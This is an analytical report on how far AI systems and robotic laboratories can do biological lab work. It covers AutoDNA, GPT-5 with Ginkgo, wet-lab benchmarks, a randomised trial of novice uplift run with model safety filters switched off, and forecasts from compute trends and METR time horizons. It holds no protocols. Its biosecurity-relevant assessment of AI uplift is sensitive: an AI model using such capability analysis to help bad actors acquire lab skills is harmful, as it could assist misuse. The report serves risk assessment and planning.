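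*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. One agent drafts a procedure, another searches the scientific literature and a third checks which chemicals are in stock. A programming agent reads each instrument's technical documents and turns its functions into a list of simple commands, each described in plain language. A machine that heats and cools samples, for instance, has two commands, one to set the temperature and one to start. When the researchers withheld these descriptions, the agent wrote only a vague outline that no machine could run. With them, it wrote working code and added an unrequested command to close the tubes before heating. This approach fills part of the gap that Beal and Rogers identified between protocols and machines.

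The team then asked AutoDNA to improve a method that uses enzymes to make DNA one letter at a time. The agents changed the washing liquid, additives and concentrations over several rounds. They reached an average yield of 97.7% per letter, comparable with the results of human specialists.

That figure comes from a strand of eight letters, and losses accumulate with length. At 97.7% per letter, about 83% of eight-letter strands are complete, but only about 10% of 100-letter strands would be (0.977^100). Matching the experts' yield per letter therefore does not give AutoDNA a practical way to make long DNA in one piece.

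In the longest experiment, AutoDNA encoded a 46-byte sentence as a DNA sequence, made the strands, stored them, read them and recovered the sentence without error. The 2025 version took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 steps, about one step a minute. The published run took 11,382 operations, according to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. This is an extremely slow way to store data. The achievement is coordinating so many instruments for so long, and the number of operations is a reasonable measure of that.

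Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) describes two more results from the *Nature* paper. AutoDNA detected a known cancer mutation, and it ran several protocols together 3.2 times faster. The second result is about scheduling, not a comparison with human scientists. In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues measured the gain against the same machines doing one job after another. Two similar procedures for a single user finished 3.6 times faster because the robots could handle their tubes together. When three users asked for different experiments, the total time fell from 473 to 304 minutes, a gain of only about 1.6 times. A busy laboratory with varied customers should expect a gain closer to 1.6 times.

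People restocked chemicals and other supplies and maintained the machines. They had also built the laboratory for work on DNA and RNA. Abolhasani, who proposed the performance measures with Volk, found AutoDNA remarkable for its autonomy and for how easily it accepts different equipment.

### Three systems side by side

The Illinois phytase platform adds a useful comparison, because its robots used living bacteria.

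| | GPT-5 with Ginkgo | AutoDNA | Illinois phytase platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Protein cost down from $698 to $422 per gram | Sentence stored in DNA and recovered exactly | Enzyme about 26 times as active near neutral pH |
| Amount of work | 29,527 mixtures in six rounds | 11,382 operations in one run | 448 variants in four rounds |
| Time | Six months | 162.9 hours for the 2025 run | Four weeks |
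| Reliability figure | 17% typical variation between copies | 97.7% yield per DNA letter (2025) | About 95% of DNA correct without checking |
| Who wrote the robots' instructions | Ginkgo staff | AI agents, using the instruments' documents | The research team |
| Other work by people | Goal, limits, better DNA and extract, preparing and loading supplies | Request, restocking, maintenance | Goal, choice of enzyme, measurement method, debugging |
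| Living cells | No, only bacterial extract | No, only DNA and RNA | Yes, bacteria |
| Range shown | One protein optimised, twelve others tried | Four applications | Two enzymes |

The reliability figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The table also shows why a single autonomy level can mislead. GPT-5 interpreted results and proposed new hypotheses, which is work for level 4 or above, but people loaded supplies and wrote the protocols, which is typical of lower levels. AutoDNA comes closer to level 4 overall, but in a narrower field. Forecasters would do better to rate planning, programming and physical work separately, because an advance in language models could quickly improve planning and programming but leave physical work unchanged.

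Other groups report similar progress with less detail. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a type of platform, built in China, that improved an enzyme used to read DNA. After three autonomous rounds, its best variant made 37% fewer sequencing errors than a commercial enzyme, and the share of successful variants rose from about 60% to 70%. Lin (2026) reported in July, in *China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai*, that a laboratory for materials and biomedical research had begun a five-day trial without human operators. Five days is a useful figure for unattended operation, but using it as a baseline would also require a count of interventions and a description of the work completed. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also has an AI biology laboratory.

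### The work that remains

**Living cells and animals.** Robots can already handle some living cells. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes one robot at Ginkgo passing a dish of live cells to another. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2022 system that grew human retinal cells and improved the method for producing them. It kept mammalian cells free of contamination over a long period, which is difficult even for people. The gap is therefore in the range of cells and procedures that machines can handle reliably. None of the three systems in the table worked with animals. Finding a drug or vaccine candidate faster does not speed up the animal studies and human trials that follow.

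The need for restocking limits how long a laboratory can run unattended. A laboratory that can plan a month of experiments but holds two days of supplies needs a visit every two days. At Ginkgo, people also had to make the bacterial extract, a skilled job that involved growing, washing, freezing and breaking open bacteria. An announcement that people "only replenish reagents" can cover both restocking a common chemical and preparing a biological ingredient, which are very different kinds of dependence on people.

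**Fault repair.** When AutoDNA needed a heater that another experiment was using, it rewrote its code to use a different machine with the same function. This could also help when a machine breaks, if the laboratory has a substitute and the fault has not trapped the samples. A person still has to repair the machine, and none of these systems has taken over work like that of the Berkeley graduate student who logs in remotely to free a jammed rack.

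AutoDNA can assemble new procedures from the commands its instruments offer, but it cannot perform a step for which the laboratory has no instrument. Its data-storage run reused a DNA-making procedure that its agents had developed earlier. Ginkgo chose not to have GPT-5 write protocols, so that the model would focus on the biology. These results don't show how either system would handle an unfamiliar procedure from a different branch of biology, particularly one whose written instructions leave out what experienced scientists do by habit.

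### Demonstrations show the best case

Developers of automated laboratories choose the task, prepare the equipment and decide when to publish, so their published results may be weak evidence of how the laboratories perform on an ordinary working day. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes one celebrated robotic result that later needed correction.

A sound demonstration proves that a particular team could do something at least once, but not that it can do it routinely. How much a single success matters depends on whose laboratory it is. A government relying on its own laboratory for an emergency vaccine needs to know how often the process works, so one success is weak evidence. If the laboratory belongs to a hostile state that can tolerate repeated failures, one success may be enough. Planners should record the best demonstrated result and the reliable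 result as separate figures, and leave the reliable result blank if nobody has measured it.

Some demonstrations also provide evidence about reliability. If any failed operation would have ruined AutoDNA's 11,382-operation run, a failure rate of one in 1,000 per operation would have given the run about a one in 90,000 chance of finishing. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would have raised that chance to about one in three. A completed run therefore suggests very reliable machinery, unless the software could recover from failures or the team made many attempts and reported the one that worked. To judge this, an assessor should ask for the number of attempts and a log of every human intervention. The AutoDNA team has published its code, sequencing data and agents' outputs, which outsiders can use to begin checking the result.

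Demonstrations can also understate present capability because publication takes time. Wu and colleagues described a 9,365-step run in July 2025, sixteen months before the *Nature* paper appeared. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a laboratory could connect a newer model to the same robots. Physical equipment changes more slowly than AI models, so a baseline for planning and programming goes out of date sooner than one for handling cells or repairing machines.

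A careful baseline for AutoDNA would be that, by November 2026, the Shanghai team had stored a 46-byte sentence in DNA and recovered it exactly at least once in its own laboratory, which people restocked and maintained. To judge how far they could rely on AutoDNA, planners would also need the number of failed attempts and the result at a second site.

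## Test scores and performance at the bench

Most published figures on AI in biology come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks done on a computer. They cost far less than laboratory trials, and developers can repeat them for every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of difficult questions about research and laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on it, compared with 21.6% for human experts, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before their release. An earlier model, OpenAI's o3, had already done twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions, according to Justen (2025) in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*.

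In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work. It gave beginners a working laboratory and a choice of leading models, including o3. They completed the main tasks about as rarely as beginners who had only the internet. The result also counts against a stronger inference that planners might make, that anyone with a good chatbot can now work in a laboratory at an expert's level.

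### What a score measures

SecureBio's 61% is the share of questions that GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly, excluding any it refused. In tests of this kind, an expert has already worked out what to ask and phrased it in technical language. At the bench, a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, guess which details matter, describe them, and judge whether the reply makes sense. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Active Site trial, suggests this as one reason test scores may overstate the help that novices get. A novice may miss a bad suggestion that an expert could spot and follow up with a better question.

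The steps of an experiment also depend on one another, unlike separate test questions. Suppose a procedure involves 20 decisions and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time. The AI would score 90% on a test that asked about each decision separately, but if a single mistake ruins the experiment, the procedure would work only about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

Errors in real laboratories usually matter less than that, because people can repeat a failed experiment and the failure often helps them find the cause. A test score can therefore overstate or understate performance at the bench. The experts behind the 21.6% baseline had PhD-level training, and their score does not imply that four-fifths of their experiments fail.

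Scores are still useful for comparing models on the same questions. A low score is also a warning, since an AI that misreads a result when given all the data is unlikely to do better in a busy laboratory. Several companies have therefore started to build benchmarks from real laboratory records.

### Benchmarks built from real experiments

OpenAI released one of these, BioBasicsBench, on 6 November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw data. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) adds that OpenAI drew them from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The material includes plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images, instrument readings and pictures of gels, which biologists use to separate molecules by size.

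OpenAI used raw data because earlier benchmarks relied on charts and images chosen for scientific papers. Scientists publish their clearest images, but everyday work also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An AI could read published charts well and still miscount the colonies on a smudged plate. In a self-driving laboratory, that error would directly affect the choice of the next experiment. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and describes where models still fall short. Even a perfect score would not show whether an AI could have produced the plate or image.

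Benchling, which makes laboratory software, has tested whether AI can help get a published procedure to work. Its staff and outside experts studied thousands of real experiments, identified the changes scientists had made to their procedures, and turned these into tasks. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 59.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 at 47.1% and Kimi K3, an open-source model, at 45.7%. Kimi K3's score may be the most important for a planner thinking about rivals or misuse, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

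Deciding what to do next appears to be harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real work in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the agent received the files that existed when the laboratory had to decide, but not the laboratory's interpretation or choice. The agent had to commit to a next step, and its answer earned or lost marks on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

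GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied, meeting 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria respectively. Astra took about 5 minutes per task and Opus about 35. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%.

Many of the criteria behind Astra's score of 41% test easier things, such as saying correctly what a measurement represents, so the score doesn't mean that Astra made the right decision in eight cases out of 20. On the 70 criteria about designing experiments, Astra met 3% and Opus, the best of the five agents, met 9%. None of the agents met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, on how a drug kills cells, four of the five designed the experiment that the laboratory wanted but ranked it second.

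Reilly and colleagues then checked whether the agents lacked the knowledge. They took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and, for each, gave Astra one extra sentence that pointed to evidence it already had without giving the answer. For the drug task, they told Astra to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish "a cause from a bystander". Astra made the right decision in all five cases, and its score on the drug task rose from 20% to 75%.

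Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the biology but do not reliably retrieve it. That is plausible, but the hints came from people who knew the answer. Knowing which evidence deserves attention is a large part of an experienced scientist's skill, so a supervisor who can supply the right hint has already done much of the work. The result is more encouraging for a laboratory with a biologist on hand than for one that runs unsupervised.

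Two features of the test make 41% an unreliable estimate of how often AI makes good decisions in general. The team reworked any task that an AI solved too easily, so difficult cases are over-represented. The answer key also records what one laboratory did, so an agent lost marks for choosing a different but equally sensible experiment. Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, offers to produce more such tasks for partners, so it benefits if the tasks look hard and important.

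### 153 beginners in a laboratory

None of these benchmarks involves a person doing physical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier public studies of people using AI were also done on a computer, and tested whether participants could plan a procedure or find information. The few studies done in a laboratory were very small or short.

The Active Site trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

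The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post. Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices, including AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without the restrictions ordinary customers face.

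Participants warmed up by measuring small amounts of liquid. They then had three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The final task was measuring RNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes these as foundational skills for many procedures in virology and molecular biology. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts. Participants had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

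| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome in advance, and AI made no detectable difference to it. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and they did so about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among all participants, the difference in success rate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It met that threshold among regular attenders, but this comparison is weaker because, if AI affected who kept coming, the two groups of attenders were no longer comparable despite random assignment.

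### What nine completions can show

The main result depends on the nine people who finished. If two more members of the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chance of finishing to about a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

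Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. Far fewer did, and outside forecasters had also greatly overestimated completions. At the observed completion rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

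The trial does rule out a high completion rate for beginners using AI. Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished, which by a standard calculation fits a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. If AI had enabled 40% of beginners to finish, about 31 would have done so. So the models of mid-2025 did not make even a fifth of beginners competent in eight weeks. Someone worried about misuse may care more about the completion rate than about the ratio between groups. The rate isn't zero, and five people with almost no experience finished without any AI.

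To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. Their statistical model allows the effect of AI to differ between tasks, but uses the result for each task to inform the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

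That is probably the best single number from the trial, but Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had committed to beforehand. It also describes only one task. For completing the whole core sequence, the same model gives an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final completion of the DNA task. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. The AI group got further in several tasks, but chance might explain the margins in some of them.

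If the advantage at intermediate steps is real, it could matter to a planner, since people who get further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But they might also reach the same difficult step a little earlier than everyone else and get stuck there. The trial ended too soon to show which would happen.

### The tacit knowledge argument

Many specialists have used tacit knowledge to explain why good test scores need not lead to good laboratory work. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people acquire through practice, usually alongside someone experienced, and cannot fully explain. These specialists argue that experiments depend on such know-how and that written instructions leave it out. A language model learns mainly from text and answers mainly in text, so it cannot pass on what nobody has managed to write down. They conclude that a novice with an AI will still fail at the bench,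 however much the AI has learned from text.

Most biologists would agree that written instructions leave things out. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that this tacit knowledge can be broken into parts, and that an AI can state them. For example, a supervisor who says that some cells "look unhappy" may be reacting to their shape, how crowded they are and the colour of the liquid around them. An AI could describe each of these signs to a beginner, or look for them in a photograph.

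An article in a Georgetown University journal argues instead that integration and hands-on experience remain the main obstacle. A beginner may understand every part of a procedure and still be unable to combine them in the right order and at the right speed while noticing when something starts to go wrong.

In the Active Site trial, more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks with no teacher, even though the work depends on clean working habits and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, both of which seem to call for tacit knowledge. A mentor is evidently not essential, but text may not have been the substitute. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and members of the AI group who used the models more were no more likely to succeed. Beginners seem to have learned by watching videos and trying again. This supports the emphasis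 on experience but suggests that people can gain it faster than many had assumed.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI group's disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

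### Wrong advice in the notebooks

Low completion rates alone can't settle the argument, because a beginner can fail through poor technique or a bad plan. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND separated these two causes for the DNA task by examining the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

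Before starting at the bench, each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This step is done entirely on a computer by comparing sequences, and manual skill can't make up for choosing the wrong piece. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make the right DNA, so most people seemed to have planned well but failed at the manual work.

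But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person had used in their last attempt.

| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Made the right DNA | 12 |

Only 29 of the 56 people could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The rate for beginners in general could be lower, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

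The conversations helped explain the bad plans. The models often gave wrong advice and handled vague or incomplete questions poorly. Hong and colleagues had already noticed some of this in the AI group, which submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better.

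This undermines the claim that the trial proves manual skill was the barrier, but it doesn't fully support Brent and McKelvey either. They make a claim about what an AI can state, and in mid-2025 the models often failed to correctly state even a step that involved no manual skill. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. Some may have had bad advice about later steps or run out of time, but lack of practice probably accounts for many of these failures.

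The reanalysis has little bearing on the Georgetown article's point about integration, because the trial hardly tested it. Active Site provided the laboratory and its equipment, stocked the materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made the trial easier than a real project in this respect. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

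However, the trial's models are now more than a year out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with newer models could find a larger benefit, which is reasonable given how much the results depended on bad advice. It is hard to say how large, because they compared the quality of the advice, not what beginners would do with it. They also reconstructed only the AI group's plans. Estimating how much the difference between the groups would grow with better advice would require the same figures for the people who planned without AI.

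A repeat of the trial could settle much of this by separately reporting the share of people with a workable plan and the share of those people who then succeed. If newer models raise only the first share, practical experience is the remaining obstacle. If they raise both, AI is also conveying some of the practical know-how.

### The same advice in trained hands

Trained scientists can already benefit greatly from AI suggestions. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio reported an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a method for copying DNA in bacteria. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes how scientists tested each proposal and gave the results to GPT-5, which then suggested further changes. The method became 79 times as efficient, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in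 the wet lab* (2025).

The beginners at Active Site also had GPT-5, though only for the last two weeks of the trial. The figures of 79 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable, because the first measures the output of a procedure and the second a person's chance of success. The scientists could carry out each suggestion competently, so a poor result showed that GPT-5's idea was poor, and GPT-5 received that feedback. A beginner's failed experiment is much weaker evidence, because the cause may have been bad pipetting rather than a bad idea.

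The effect of AI depends heavily on who uses it. A state laboratory with trained staff may gain far more from a new model than a lone beginner does, and planners will not see that difference in a trial with only beginners.

### Letting the AI use the tools

Participants had trouble with the DNA task partly because of how they used the models. They asked a chatbot about sequences and acted on its answer, whereas a biologist would normally use specialist software to compare the sequences and check the plan. Hong and colleagues mention newer AI systems for biology that make fewer errors of this kind, and caution against treating their own results as an estimate for models with extra tools.

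An agent that runs the software itself would remove some of the opportunities for error. The agents that Lee, Worland and colleagues tested for RAND managed the first steps of running it. This is relevant to the tacit knowledge debate because doctoral students often learn from colleagues which program suits a problem and what to type into it.

An agent can complete the first steps of a task and still fail. It can start the right program and then misread its output, or produce a design that no laboratory can make. RAND's test belongs with the other computer-based evidence. It is better evidence about planning, which went wrong for 31 participants in the DNA task, than about manual work, which went wrong for 17.

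### When a robot does the handling

Robots change the tacit knowledge argument, because much of the know-how that beginners lack is manual skill. A robot dispenses the same volume at the same speed every time and needs no practice. Engineers have moved the know-how into the equipment and its instructions. For example, Ginkgo's staff diluted stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately.

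Results from the DNA task allow a rough estimate of how much better handling and better advice would each help. If a flawless robot had carried out the plans that the AI group used in their last attempts, it would have made the right DNA for 29 people instead of 12. If all 60 people who requested materials had instead received correct advice but still worked by hand, about 25 would have made the right DNA, assuming the same 41% success rate. Better handling or better advice alone would have roughly doubled the number of successes, and only the two together could have brought it close to 60.

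A robot will also carry out a bad plan unless someone has programmed a check, whereas an experienced technician might question the choice of DNA pieces before joining them. Automated laboratories therefore need an AI that can catch its own mistakes, and standard benchmarks rarely test for this ability.

OpenAI has begun to examine performance at the bench in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of an exercise by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a task that would have taken several weeks in a real one. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from errors and interpret the data, with no human guidance after the start.

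This simulation is much closer to the work of a self-driving laboratory than a set of questions is. But a simulation contains only the faults its designers thought of, and this one assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility. OpenAI also says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Until someone compares simulated runs with real ones, planners cannot tell whether success in the simulation predicts success with actual samples.

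Robots can make up for some of the weakness that LabBench found in how AI chooses experiments. When a test takes an hour and uses a drop of liquid, a laboratory can run hundreds of them, so it hardly matters if the AI ranks the best one second. Ginkgo's system did roughly this with thousands of mixtures of bacterial extract. This approach is much less practical with living cells because, as Reilly and colleagues point out, they grow and respond at their own pace, so each experiment can take weeks. If the AI chooses the wrong experiment, the laboratory loses those weeks even if the robot handles the cells perfectly.

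## Projecting capability from trends and bottlenecks

Benchmarks and laboratory trials measure what AI and robots could do when they were tested, but a planner deciding whether to build a laboratory that will open in 2030 needs an estimate for 2030. Forecasters often extrapolate, measuring how fast something has grown and assuming it will keep growing at that pace. They can also look for the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process, and ask what would have to change for it to go faster. Extrapolation has a mixed record in biology. Extending one well-known trend gave a date about 50 years too late, while extending another predicted much faster progress than occurred.

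### From a growth rate to a date

A forecaster begins by choosing a measure. At the National Academies workshop in April 2024, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, used training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from published details, and models trained with more compute had generally performed better. But compute is an input, so it does not directly measure what a model can do.

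According to Besiroglu, compute for major biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences, had doubled about every four months, compared with every six months for major AI systems in general. A four-month doubling time means compute grows eightfold each year.

The forecaster also needs a threshold. For example, an October 2023 White House executive order set reporting rules for any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the forecaster could ask when a biological sequence model would pass that mark. The largest such model in 2023 was xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that its training had taken about 6 × 10^23 operations by the middle of that year.

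A quantity that doubles every d months takes d × log₂(R) months to grow by a factor of R, where log₂(R) is the number of doublings needed. Here R is about 167, which takes about 7.4 doublings. At four months each, that is about 30 months, so the model would arrive around the end of 2025.

Finally, the forecaster repeats the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible growth rates. Epoch AI found that a single growth curve fitted the data poorly because researchers were training small models alongside large ones. It therefore left out the smallest models in each year and got growth of 8.7 to 10.4 times a year, depending on how many it dropped. Those rates put the date between 26 and 28 months away.

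Besiroglu did not make this forecast, and it would have been badly wrong. The range is narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about which small models to exclude and leaves out any doubt that the growth will continue.

### What happened to the four-month doubling

Besiroglu expected the performance of AI systems in biology to keep improving rapidly and predictably for at least three to four more years, because compute and data were both growing fast. If compute had kept doubling every four months, it would have grown 512-fold in three years (nine doublings) and 4,096-fold in four (twelve doublings).

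Growth had already slowed. Epoch AI later expanded its collection to 361 biology models, separated protein language models from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, and analysed only the largest of each. It also allowed the growth rate to change once, at whatever date fitted best. For protein language models that date was May 2021, almost three years before the workshop. From then on, their compute grew by about 3.7 times a year, with an interval from 2.0 to 6.0. Compute for specialised models grew by only about 2.2 times a year. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes the same pattern of rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 followed by a slowdown.

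| Growth a year | Growth in three years | 10^26 operations reached |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times (the 2024 figure) | 512 times | End of 2025 |
| 6.0 times | 216 times | Spring 2026 |
| 3.7 times | 51 times | Spring 2027 |
| 2.0 times | 8 times | Late 2030 |

The 2024 estimate covered about six years, so it mixed the fast early period with the slower one. This would have been hard to confirm at the time. Even the later analysis rests on 18 large protein language models, and when Epoch AI resampled the data, some samples fitted an unbroken trend better. Using the ten largest models at each date instead of the top four gives growth of 2.7 times a year, with an interval from 0.7 to 8.3, which includes both shrinkage and the original eightfold rate. A forecaster in 2024 could still have drawn separate lines through the early and late data, noticed they differed, and given a range of years instead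 of months.

The latest figures are lower still. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which includes models from early 2026, puts the largest biology-specific training runs at about 10^24 operations. The largest runs have therefore doubled less than once since xTrimoPGLM-100B, while the trend of doubling every four months would have produced more than seven doublings. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small share of models and knows little about drug companies' private models, so a larger run may exist. To fit the trend, it would have to be about 100 times larger than the largest known runs.

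The slowdown doesn't refute what Besiroglu said about performance. AI became much more useful in biology after 2024, but many of the gains came from general-purpose language models such as GPT-5, whose developers use around 100 times as much compute as the largest biology-specific training runs. Someone who tracked only specialist biology models would have missed those gains.

Epoch AI now considers the supply and quality of data a bigger constraint on biology models than compute. At a 2024 workshop, Besiroglu pointed out that databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, enough to support several more years of growth. But a sequence lists only a protein's amino acids, not what the protein does, and experimental results are much scarcer. The main database of experimentally determined protein structures was growing by 6.5% a year, a rate that would double it in 11 years. At the same workshop,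 Erika Alden DeBenedictis valued that database's data at about $10 billion. A forecast of biological capability should probably follow the slow growth of measurements like these more closely than the growth of compute.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The trend tracks the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, which is more useful to a planner than compute because it measures an output rather than an input. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls from near-certain success on tasks that take people little time towards failure on those that take them much longer. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

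*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the best models in March 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

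A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach month-long software tasks in about September 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would get there in mid-2028.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites a model whose horizon METR could place only between 5 and 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to be hard for that model. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks in November, which should narrow such ranges.

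METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. People often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A laboratory manager cannot tell from the horizon which of these groups a particular job belongs to.

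### Why the software trend does not carry over to experiments

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore weak evidence that an AI able to run a day-long biology experiment now will be able to run a month-long one next autumn. METR expects time horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, so a forecaster might reasonably borrow the growth rate as a first guess, but would still need a measured starting point for laboratory work.

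The growth rate may not transfer either, because much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software rewards its successes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A model can try thousands of programs in an hour, but a laboratory that runs ten-day experiments and waits for each result before starting the next gets about 36 results a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but similarly warns that progress on tasks with hard-to-check answers may not have sped up as much.

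METR's own update provides some direct evidence of this. When models had to design new tests of AI, a task similar to designing an experiment, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

Even within software, performance on a benchmark differs from performance at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks in the company without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the real horizon at least doubled over those seven months. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work: agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those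 that involved launching one.

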